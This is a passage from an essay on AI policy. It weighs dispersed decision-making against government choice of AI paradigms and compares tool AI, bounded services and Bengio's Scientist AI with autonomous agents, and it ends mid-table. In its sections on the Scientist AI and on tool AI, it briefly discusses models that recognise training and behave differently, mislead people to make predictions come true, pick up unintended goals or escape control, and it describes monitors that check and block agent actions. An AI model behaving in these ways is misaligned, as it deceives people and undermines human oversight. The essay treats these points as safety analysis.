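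Their proposals for health care and education rest on a different argument. Government insurance programmes paid for 43 percent of American health spending in 2023, and public money covers about 92 percent of spending on schools. A government that buys so much of a service has to decide what kind of AI it will pay for and cannot simply leave that decision to the market.

Acemoglu comes closest to a general answer in his World Bank slides from May 2026, although he does not mention Gans. He rejects the presumption that new technologies are best unless someone proves otherwise. Inventors benefit people who never pay them, take customers from rivals and change the lives of workers who had no part in the decision, so he expects prices to be wrong nearly everywhere in innovation. This is a good reason not to assume that the market is right, but it does not establish which way it errs. Companies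 that pursue AGI also produce knowledge that others use for free, which by itself would suggest that they invest too little in AGI.

There is good evidence of particular market distortions, especially in taxes, but very little evidence of their combined effect on AI. A government can correct the tax code without knowing the combined effect, but it would need to know much more to justify a large subsidy for one paradigm or a ban on another.

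### What employment figures can show

The effects of AI on employment in 2026 are uneven. In *No Widespread Displacement…* (August 2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

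These results are compatible with very different forecasts. In April, the Carnegie Endowment divided opinion on AI and work into three camps. The first expects AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the second expects gradual change over several decades, and the third expects more new opportunities than losses. The first camp would predict an early fall in hiring among the young, but such a fall could also be the start of a slower adjustment.

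Even large job losses would not prove that the market had chosen the wrong paradigm. Tractors displaced many farm workers but also made food cheaper. Showing that automation was a mistake would require comparing it with what another form of AI would have achieved, and counting the gains to customers as well as the losses to workers. Steady employment would not prove that the market had chosen well either, because tool AI might still have produced higher wages or better medicine.

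The losses can matter greatly even if the market chose well. The AEI post predicts that higher productivity will eventually raise wages. During Britain's industrial revolution, weavers' earnings fell by two thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, and Acemoglu dates the improvement for workers in general to the 1830s, about eighty years after the first phase began. He credits political reform, labour organisation and a change in the direction of technology, and denies that the market would have corrected itself. Economic historians disagree about how much each of these contributed, but whatever the cause, the improvement came too late for weavers who had lost their livelihoods in 1810.

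Economists could test the market better by comparing similar companies that differ in the suspected distortion, such as those that face different taxes on labour or whose workers earn different rents. If the companies with more reason to automate got less output for their money, that would be evidence of excessive automation, even in a country with full employment.

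## Dispersed knowledge: the case for leaving the choice to many separate decisions

One argument against the government choosing between AI paradigms is that officials can't know which would serve people better. On this view, the relevant knowledge is scattered among companies, hospitals, laboratories and households, which can use it only if they decide for themselves. Someone can hold this view and still accept that markets make mistakes and that a government could hold back AGI if it tried.

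### Hayek and local knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) asked how a society can make good use of knowledge that no one person has in full. He accepted that every economy involves planning, and thought the dispute was over whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should each make their own plans.

Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But most economic decisions also depend on "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. A manager knows which machine is idle and which worker has a skill the firm is wasting. Nobody can send this knowledge to a ministry as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine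 which decision is right.

People who decide locally still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and they learn it from prices. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know why the price rose, and they can adjust without knowing.

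Acemoglu's two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics show how this applies to AI. An airline's head of maintenance may know that one base has veteran mechanics who would do well with the Assistant, while another cannot recruit any and would be better off with the Automator. A minister who chose one tool for the whole country would choose wrongly for one of the bases.

Hayek's argument assumes that the people deciding have the relevant knowledge and that prices supply the rest. Both assumptions are doubtful for the largest dangers of AI. An airline has no local knowledge about whether people could control a superintelligence, which is a scientific question. And no price rises when an AI system makes strangers less safe. The argument is therefore strong against officials who want to pick the right AI for each workplace, but much weaker against a ban on a form of AI that scientists have good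 reason to think dangerous. Hayek had accepted a year earlier, in *The Road to Serfdom*, that a state could ban certain poisons and still have a competitive economy.

AI may also make central planning easier. Company software now records much of what only a foreman used to know, and a planner with a capable model could read far more of it than any statistics office could in 1945. But people learn many things only by experimenting, and a planner can't collect that knowledge before someone has run the experiment.

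### Polanyi's jigsaw

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) made a similar argument about research. He imagined a group of helpers who have to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If they divide the pieces equally and work alone, few of the pieces fit together. If each gets a full copy of the puzzle, the group hardly does better than its best member. They do best by working on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever someone adds a piece, the others can see what has become possible. A supervisor who directed every move would slow the group to the speed of one person.

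Polanyi thought scientists work like this when they read one another's results and choose their own next problem. Referees and appointment committees hold them to shared standards of plausibility, importance and originality. He had also taken part in an attempt at central coordination. In 1945 a British grants committee asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects that deserved support, and committees of eminent scientists drew them up over the following year. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial. The lists seem to have had almost no effect on universities.

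Polanyi also doubted that anyone could foresee the uses of research. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, although Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months after the programme. Polanyi concluded that people can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but cannot shape it.

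The story is weaker evidence than Polanyi supposed. Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb in 1905, but by January 1945 thousands of people on a secret government project were building one. Polanyi excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument, where people pick a practical goal and often reach it. The companies pursuing AGI resemble those laboratories more than his republic of independent scientists. They also keep many results from their rivals, so each company's researchers can see only part of the field's work.

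Polanyi also conceded that a state can stop a whole branch of science, as the Soviet Union stopped genetics for 25 years. A government that wants to prevent one form of AI therefore does not need to shape research, though it can't know what else it will lose.

His argument is more of an obstacle to a government that wants to promote tool AI, since he would give research money to whatever scientists think most promising. If most AI researchers consider AGI the highest goal of their field, funding that follows their judgement will mostly go to more work on AGI. He admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work, but thought the risk worth taking.

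### Permission to experiment

In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016) extends the case to technology in general. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should have to show that it would do serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must prove an invention is harmless before using it. One of his examples is the genetic testing company 23andMe, which American regulators ordered in 2013 to stop marketing health information with its $99 home kit. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) applies the same contrast to AI.

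Thierer's main reason is that people learn from mistakes, including how to make things safe. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were dangerous at first and improved because of their failures. In *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It* (2022), he says precaution has held back learning in energy and transport.

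Aviation owes its safety to a mixture of the two approaches. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson points to backup systems, standard designs, trained operators and careful tracking of minor failures, all under strict controls that hardly anyone opposes. The Wright brothers needed no permit, and free experiment suited a time when a crash killed one or two volunteers. It would suit a full passenger jet much less well, and airlines today need many permits.

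Trial and error works only if somebody notices the error, survives it and has time to change course. Thierer accepts that these conditions sometimes fail. In *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), he allows outright bans on risks that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic. Requiring all five sets a very high bar. A 5 percent chance of losing control of AGI would not count as "highly probable", but the harm could be severe enough to justify a ban anyway.

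The strict version of precaution is no better, because nobody can prove that a new technology is harmless. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) acknowledges that there are many softer versions and that neither side has a widely shared definition of technological harm. A precautionary test that counts lost jobs as harm would reject almost every useful machine, but one that doesn't would allow an AI that replaced every mechanic in the country.

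### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is hard to time a decision about technology. Early on, people can still control a technology, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, Americans already owned millions of cars when a chemist showed in the 1950s that exhaust fumes were causing the smog in Los Angeles, and by then nobody could easily redesign the city or its cars.

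People on both sides of the debate about AI paradigms can appeal to this dilemma. Supporters of an early choice argue that waiting makes change harder, because companies that have reorganised around autonomous agents will fight to keep them. Defenders of separate decisions respond that a government that chooses while the choice is still easy is mostly guessing. Each side is right about part of the problem, so the dilemma alone doesn't settle whether a government should act.

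Collingridge's own answer, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected, was to expect mistakes and make them easy to correct. He favoured small steps, low fixed costs, quick discovery of errors and keeping several technologies available. He distrusted projects such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, which had long lead times, huge units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He thought societies should generally avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally.

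A reversible option may be worth choosing even if it is less profitable when it works. Suppose a hospital can hand its patient records to an autonomous agent and dismiss the clerks, or keep the clerks and give them an AI adviser. The agent is worth 10 if it works and −20 if it fails, because the hospital then has to rebuild the department. The adviser is worth 7 if it works and −2 if it fails. If both have the same chance of failure, p, the agent is worth 10 − 30p on average and the adviser 7 − 9p. The adviser is better when p exceeds one in seven, or about 14 percent. The hospital needs a rough idea of how likely failure is and what recovery would cost, but it doesn't have to foresee exactly what will go wrong.

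How reversible AI is depends as much on what people do with it as on the paradigm.

| Decision | How hard it is to reverse | What would make it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribing to a general model | Easy, if other suppliers exist | Keeping data in a form that rival software can read |
| Dismissing the staff whom an agent replaces | Hard, because people move on and lose their skills | Keeping some staff in practice |
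| Building data centres for ever larger models | Hard, because most of the money is gone | Building in stages, with chips that suit several methods |
| Publishing a model's weights | Practically impossible, because copies remain | Offering access through the developer's own computers first |
| Building a superintelligence that escapes control | Probably impossible | Solving the control problem beforehand |

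Collingridge also gave a reason to doubt that separate decisions keep options open. Competitors may all try to perfect the same technology instead of exploring others. Planners can make this worse through what he called the hedging circle. In his energy example, they forecast high demand to be safe and build large power stations. Customers then get used to plentiful electricity, and the forecast comes true. AI companies that build data centres for expected demand could create some of that demand in the same way.

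Genus and Stirling note that the small steps Collingridge advised may be too slow for urgent problems such as climate change, and that he never explained how to identify the people a technology affects or give them real influence.

### Design, resilience and many AIs

*On the Limits of Design* (Mökander, 2021) applies Hayek's later work to AI. Hayek distinguished an order that somebody designs, such as a company, from one that grows out of many people's actions, such as a language. Mökander thinks attempts to design a good society with AI are limited in two ways. First, people disagree about what such a society would be like, and each would rather leave the burden of building it to others. Second, complex societies react to interventions in ways no designer can predict.

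Mökander nevertheless rejects both laissez-faire and technological determinism. He recommends consulting the people affected, introducing changes gradually and leaving room for unexpected discoveries. He observes that an existing system may be improvable, but that its flaws do not prove another would be better. This advice is sensible, but it helps with AGI only if people can introduce AGI gradually.

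The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think of advanced AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and customers have to decide to use them. They would therefore deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can run on paper records for a week is safer whether a criminal, a faulty AI or a power cut takes down its computers.

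Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. The possibility that it doesn't matters as much, since resilience is of little use against a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover. The progress of general models since the essay appeared doesn't refute their argument, because they distinguish between the progress of AI methods and their spread, but it leaves institutions less time to become resilient. They also favor a particular paradigm, in which AI remains a tool under human control, and they differ from Acemoglu mainly in thinking that this needs no drastic intervention.

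The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a more political case for dispersal. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which the most trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" one, in which almost everybody has access to powerful AIs that check one another. Naam expects accidents and misuse in the plural world. But he thinks the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers the single system.

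One reader replied to Naam that diversity is not automatically good, and gave a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as an example. The comparison is fair if defenders cannot repair the damage that attackers do. A million helpful AIs could find and fix flaws in software, but could not recall an engineered virus once it had spread. Plurality may also conflict with Collingridge's advice, because publishing a model's weights spreads power widely and is almost impossible to undo.

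Most of what people propose fits neither of Naam's two futures. A country would not create a singleton by banning one dangerous form of AI, and Siddarth and colleagues want funders to deliberately support many decentralised projects. Plurality may even need such support, because in Arthur's model many separate purchases can end with everyone using the same technology.

AI could also undermine dispersed knowledge. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, worries about agents that frame people's choices to steer them towards supposedly better ones. He argues that, at a large enough scale, this would weaken the decentralised learning through which people find out what is true. He wants developers to build agents that ask questions and encourage open-ended inquiry. If most managers consult the same few models, their legally separate decisions no longer draw on much separate knowledge.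 A follower of Hayek might therefore have to care a great deal about which form of AI people use.

### When nobody can undo the mistake

Leaving a choice to many separate groups helps when one success is enough, but it is dangerous when one mistake can cause a disaster. Suppose ten laboratories independently look for a cure, each with a 10 percent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Now suppose ten laboratories independently consider the same disastrous experiment, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is also about 65 percent. Philosophers call this second problem the unilateralist's curse. Laboratories can reduce the danger by sharing their doubts and listening to each other, but competitors have less reason to do so.

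Separate decisions also go wrong when the costs fall on outsiders. Suppose a company saves $100,000 a year by running an agent that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $1 million a year, so society would be better off without the agent. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would switch the agent off. But a company worth $20 million can lose only $20 million, so its expected cost is $20,000 a year and it keeps the agent running. Compulsory insurance could make the company pay for the full risk and still leave the decision to the company, but it would not work for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

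Parson describes three cases in which scientists feared that research itself might cause a catastrophe: the first gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, later work to make deadly flu viruses spread more easily, and particle colliders that a few physicists thought might destroy the Earth. Gene-splicing researchers paused, assessed the risk, tightened laboratory safety and carried on, and no catastrophe followed. Governments could impose such pauses fairly easily because they paid for much of the work and the researchers formed a small community. Parson admits that the good outcomes may reflect either good judgement or luck. AI has far more private funding, and he counts it among the loosely defined technologies that are hardest to control.

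Defenders of separate decisions reply that a mistaken central choice is irreversible too. If a government refuses an AI that would have cured a disease, patients will die whom it could have saved, and nobody will ever know which ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, similarly argues that when an energy technology might help prevent a climate catastrophe, it is unclear whether restricting it is the cautious choice.

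Nuclear power shows how large this kind of mistake can be. Parson cites estimates that the Chernobyl disaster will eventually cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal plants caused about 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. A country that rejected nuclear power as too dangerous and burned coal instead probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

The reply is right that refusal isn't automatically safe. But Soviet geneticists eventually went back to work, and a society that wrongly refused AGI for twenty years could still change its mind, despite its losses. Nobody could change course after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. If the danger is credible, this justifies accepting considerable but not unlimited losses to avoid it. The advantage of refusal shrinks if enforcing it worldwide would require a body so powerful that nobody could later remove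 it.

### Ruling out a few forms

A middle position is that governments would ban the few forms of AI whose failure nobody could correct, and leave everything else to separate decisions. This takes much less knowledge than choosing the best paradigm. For example, biologists can oppose making mirror bacteria without knowing which drugs to develop instead. Parson takes a similar position. He thinks governments may have to control some technologies before understanding the risks well, provided that regulators can tighten or loosen the rules as they learn. He accepts that this would move some power from elected bodies to technical experts.

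Lawmakers would have trouble defining the kind of AI they had rejected. Parson notes that scientists easily got round clumsy laws against cloning as their techniques advanced. A ban on "autonomous agents" might cover a harmless program that orders more printer paper, yet miss a general model that somebody could easily turn into an agent. Regulators could instead test models for particular abilities, such as breaking into networks or copying themselves to other computers without help. They would have to run the tests during development, since a dangerous model might do harm before anyone released it.

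People can also accept the principle and still disagree widely about what it covers. Narayanan and Kapoor might find few forms of AI that nobody could correct. Someone who expects AGI to escape human control would rule out the main goal of several of the largest AI companies. People who worry mostly about wages would get little from the middle position, because it leaves the choice between replacing and assisting workers to employers and later rules.

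Refusals should be easy to correct if they prove mistaken. A legislature could let each ban expire after five years unless legislators voted to renew it, and meanwhile pay for research into whether the danger was real. This would address much of the worry about permanent mistakes, but it would also give companies and rival states an expiry date to prepare for.

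## Tool AI and other alternatives: whether they can compete with autonomous systems

A society that refuses autonomous agents, whether for five years or permanently, needs something else to use in its hospitals, laboratories and offices. Engineers have proposed several alternatives, and some of them probably work. But customers may not buy them while agents are on sale, and a government might have to pay for them indefinitely.

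### Bounded services and specialist models

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that very advanced AI could take the form of a large collection of services. Each service would do one bounded task with limited time and computing power, and then stop. To plan a hospital, one service might draft designs, another might estimate their costs and a third might look for fire risks, while the hospital's board chose among the results. The work of improving the services would also be divided into such tasks, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself.

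A buyer of such services gives up a single system that follows the whole project for months and acts when it notices a problem. Somebody has to divide up the work, and information gets lost between services, as it does between departments. Drexler's design also couldn't stop anyone from combining the services into an agent. Drexler accepts that agents are a serious concern, and describes the importance of that concern as "assumed, not debated" in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*.

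Belova and colleagues propose a similar "society" of small specialist models, but they say more about how to train them. They think language models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding, because those fields already have exact rules and concepts to learn from. In medicine, engineers would first build a knowledge graph, a map of facts such as which drug blocks which enzyme. A program would turn chains of linked facts into practice questions with reliable answers. A model small enough to run outside a data centre would then train on those questions. If the law changed, engineers could replace the legal specialist without retraining the others.

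Working precedents exist in single fields. AlphaGeometry, for example, combines a language model with a program that applies the rules of geometry, and it can solve problems from the mathematics Olympiad. But somebody has to build the map for each field, and much of what experts know may not fit into one. An experienced nurse can often tell that a patient is about to get worse without being able to state the rule. Developers would also give up the unplanned breadth of a large general model, which may help with questions that belong to no established field.

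### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, leads LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. He wants to build a "Scientist AI" that understands the world but has no goals in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central part, a Predictor that estimates the probability that a given statement is true.

The Predictor would differ from today's models partly in its training data. Language models learn to imitate human writing, including writing by people who lie or want power. LawZero would label most text as somebody's claim. For example, the data would record that a company called its drug safe on a certain date, but not that the drug is safe. Only measurements, proofs and the like, and hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate, would be written as plain factual statements. To explain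 why the company made its claim, the Predictor would have to consider how likely the drug is to be safe.

Training would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that a good climate model has no preference about whether its answer makes us do something stupid. A system rewarded when its predictions come true might learn to make the world easier to predict, for instance by misleading people. LawZero therefore wants to train the Predictor only to explain a fixed set of past data.

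Ordinary code around the Predictor would decide which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, it would use the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a harm the designers had specified. Suppose the odds are 1 to 1,000 if the system withholds the answer and 1 to 200 if it releases it. Releasing the answer would multiply the odds by five, so a system that allowed no more than a doubling would withhold it.

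The same Predictor could check the actions of another company's agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates whether the patch would fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The surrounding software then blocks the patch if the risks exceed preset limits.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

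probability ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of error before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is hard to show that *R* and *C* are small, and nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

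Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, since the errors may not be independent. A single blind spot, such as failing to recognise a certain kind of flattery, could cause all 10,000, and the chance of disaster would then be close to the chance of that blind spot. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or any agent someone builds on top of the Predictor.

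LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing core components. In late November, LawZero's research page still listed no results from a trained Scientist AI. The one experiment on the page used existing language models, which could usually tell when and where researchers had disturbed their internal activity. Developers sometimes cause similar disturbances during training, so a model might learn to recognise that it is in training and behave differently. This possibility is a reason to worry about current methods, but the experiment doesn't show that Bengio's would work.

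Bengio described two planned experiments in the interview. LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also retrain a larger existing model in the new way, which would give a more capable system but lose the mathematical guarantee. Most of the open models that LawZero had already tried seemed to have been trained to do well on standard tests, and their scores fell after a little further training of any kind, so it is hard to tell whether the new method reduces ability.

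LawZero had then raised about $35 million from donors and was negotiating with governments for more, but Bengio thought a full-scale model would cost billions. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said some critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because the leading models improve so quickly and cost so much to match.

A Scientist AI would not learn from rewards in the world, and it would sometimes refuse to answer when a rival product would. Bengio still expects it to be more capable than current models, because it would look for causes and reason in steps that someone can check. Nobody has tested this. If it were used as a guard on agents, though, it would not have to outperform them. A company that runs thousands of agents has a reason to buy an independent monitor, and Bengio thinks companies are more likely to add to their systems than to replace them. He also plans to build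 agents on top of the Predictor, so his alternative may become a safer way to make agents.

### Tools for workers

AI that helps workers is defined by a person still doing the job, so it could run on a general model, a specialist model or a Scientist AI. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that he wants a tool that would find the best research in a field, ignore the worst, present what matters in the user's situation and let the user question it. An employer who chose such a tool over an agent would keep paying a skilled worker and accept that the work goes only as fast as that worker can think.

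Acemoglu also told Fortune that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". He meant this as a reason to doubt optimistic forecasts, but it also implies that choosing tools will mean giving up larger productivity gains as AI gets closer to AGI.

### Why tools may turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain why AI could remain a tool. A tool and an agent might both calculate the best route, but the tool would display it and the agent would drive there. Someone who disliked the tool's route could choose another, and the tool would have no reason to trick them.

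The writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that most people want directions only so they can reach their destination. Gwern expects customers to prefer agents for most purposes, partly because the human becomes the slowest step. For example, if a job takes ten hours, software might do nine of them while a person spends the last hour checking. If better software cuts its part to nine minutes, the job takes 69 minutes, 60 of which are the person's checking. Removing the person would then cut the job to nine minutes, while even infinitely fast software would still leave the hour of checking.

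Barnett and colleagues make the same argument with an example of cleaning rooms. Suppose a cleaner needs an hour for each room, and a robotic arm and a better vacuum cleaner reduce this to 20 minutes. Cleaning 1,000 rooms an hour would still take 334 cleaners. A robot that needed the full hour would be slower than any of them, but a factory could make 1,000 robots. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will help workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, but expect it to replace them later.

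The extent to which people are a bottleneck depends on how often the machines need them. If a person spent two minutes approving each of the 1,000 rooms, the robots would need 34 supervisors. If the robots needed help in only 1 percent of rooms, for ten minutes each time, two people would be enough. Such a firm would still have human oversight, but its robots would be autonomous agents and more than 300 cleaners would have lost their jobs. The example is therefore a better argument against involving people in every task than against human oversight.

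Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a large record of random movements would contain hardly any successes to learn from. An agent can instead try its best guess, see what happens and try again. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, but surpassed people only after playing against itself and exploring positions missing from the human games. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided that it learns when acting does not help.

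Gwern's argument is convincing about training but less so about the finished product. He counts nearly any choice a program makes as an action, including which part of an image to examine and how long to keep calculating. A program for reading X-rays can make both choices and still leave the diagnosis to a doctor. AlphaGo practised in simulated games, but its makers could still have sold it as an adviser to human players.

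However, a system trained to get results may pick up goals that its makers didn't intend, even if it only gives advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further and argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants this. Bengio proposes not training AIs to get results. He told 80,000 Hours that a good predictor could estimate how much it would learn from each possible experiment, and people or a guarded agent could then run the best ones. The predictor could also learn from records of other agents' actions. But developers would have to retrain it to absorb many new results, and an agent that learned directly from its own attempts might adapt sooner.

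### When a human check is worth its delay

Even a company that cares only about profit will sometimes pay a person to check an AI's work. Small error rates can be expensive in a laboratory. Ryan Kosai, whose company Potato automates experiments, told R&D World that being 95 percent correct about volumes of liquid can ruin an entire experiment. If an experiment needs 20 volumes and the AI has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Potato lets a language model propose ideas but leaves the volumes to conventional software that always calculates them the same way.

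Suppose an AI writes plans for experiments, and a bad plan wastes $2,000. A technician who reviews the plans catches 80 percent of the bad ones. Each review costs $40, made up of $15 for the technician's time and $25 for the delay. The review is worth its cost if

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of checking.

If 5 percent of the plans are bad, each review saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80 on average, so the laboratory should keep the technician. If better AI reduces the error rate to 1 percent, a review saves only $16, which is less than it costs. Reviews break even at an error rate of 2.5 percent.

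Reviewers also make mistakes. If the technician spoils 1 percent of the good plans by changing them, that costs about $19 per review when 5 percent of plans are bad, and the review is still worthwhile. But when only 1 percent are bad, the technician's mistakes cost $19.80 per review and their corrections save only $16, so the laboratory would do better without the review even if it were free.

The result changes if errors are very costly. If a bad plan could kill a patient, and the laboratory put the loss at $10 million, the same review would be worthwhile even if only one plan in 10,000 were bad. Each review would save $800 on average, and the harm from false corrections would be small as long as a spoiled plan only wasted $2,000. Better AI will therefore tend to remove people from routine work before dangerous work.

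A company deciding whether to keep human approval of an AI system's actions weighs the costs it expects to pay itself. If the victims of the system's errors cannot sue, the company will drop the approval step too early. But if an attacker can steal the company's data in seconds, waiting ten minutes for approval may do more harm than most mistakes an automated defence would make, and both the company and its customers would want the defence to act without approval.

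### People and AI together

Chess has the longest record of people and AI working as a team. In "advanced chess", each player may consult a chess program. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and people added a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help to prepare the openings. A person and a program together could beat the program alone, but only for a decade or so.

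Experiments in other fields have found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to lose accuracy when they made decisions and did better when they created something, such as a text. If people were better than the AI at a task, the AI usually helped them, but if the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. Most participants had not worked with the AI for long, and teams that train together may do better. But the models were also much weaker than those of 2026, so the AI is now more likely to be the better of the two.

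Hurricane forecasting allows a comparison outside the laboratory between AI alone and people using AI. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have consulted Google DeepMind's AI model since June 2025 when preparing their official forecasts. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the model alone predicted the paths of storms more accurately on average than the official forecasts did. This result covers only one season, but it suggests that expert judgement may no longer improve the predicted path. People still decide whom to evacuate, which depends on much more than the path.

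### General and specialised models in 2026

Later results count heavily against Acemoglu's 2025 argument in Prospect that it is hard to get deep expertise from an AI that is "a jack of all trades". In July 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In 2026, the general model behind Anthropic's Fable and Mythos settled two open questions about black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

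These successes are all in fields with exact rules and answers that someone can check, so they are compatible with the view of Belova and colleagues that AI reasons best where such rules already exist. Acemoglu could reply that most jobs are not like this. In June 2026, Fortune reported that he still did not think AI was great at hard tasks. He may be right about nursing or management, where there is seldom a clear answer to learn from. But he can no longer argue that being general prevents a model from becoming expert, and a specialist model for mathematics or physics now has strong general competitors.

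DeepMind's hurricane model is good evidence that specialised AI can still lead its field. It learned from numerical weather records, which are very different from the text that most general models train on, and forecasting doesn't require knowledge of unrelated subjects. AlphaFold had the same kind of advantage with proteins. Both also relied on public investment, because weather agencies had collected observations for decades and biologists had deposited protein structures in a public database. Specialised AI may be scarce in other fields because nobody has paid for comparable data.

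Specialised systems may also remain in use as tools for general ones. An agent that plans a shipping route does not need to learn meteorology if it can use a weather model. Much of the intelligence in an economy of agents could come from tools that only predict, so the makers of those tools could do well even if customers wanted agents. This would do little to keep people in charge, because the tools' users would be machines.

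### Drago on talent and demand

Drago gives two reasons why AI for workers could compete with full automation. The first is that very few researchers can push AI forward, so their choices matter. Drago says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add another $500 million. If more of these researchers built tools for workers, the tools would improve faster and automation would slow down.

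Companies building tool AI would have to hire top researchers, and a start-up can't match an offer of $1.5 billion. Some researchers might accept less money for work they believed in, but probably not enough of them to hold back the largest companies. Talent may also become less scarce as AI takes over more of the research. Claude already writes most of the code Anthropic adds to its own software.

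The other reason is demand from workers who fear replacement. They far outnumber the companies trying to automate work, and Drago thinks individuals try new products faster than large companies do. Makers of tools would then get feedback sooner, improve their products and lower their costs. He accepts that tools may not stay competitive at every task forever.

When Drago wrote this in late 2025, he and Barnett's company agreed that tools were more useful than agents. That is much less true in software now that agents complete large projects there. Drago's argument remains more plausible for work that depends on what one person knows about their customers, patients or machines. His start-up, Workshop Labs, is developing AI that learns from a single person's data and serves only that person. But Drago expects these AIs to complete tasks and trade information on their users' behalf, which would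 make them agents. His proposal would change who owns the agents and who earns money from them, but people would still hand over much of their work.

### Possible, profitable or subsidised

A technically possible alternative can still fail commercially, though public support may sustain it. The proposals differ on technical feasibility, commercial viability and public support.

| Proposal | Can engineers build it? | Could it compete without help? | What public support could add |
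|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Yes, for many separate tasks | Yes, where work divides easily; probably not for long projects that keep changing | Common standards for joining and checking services |
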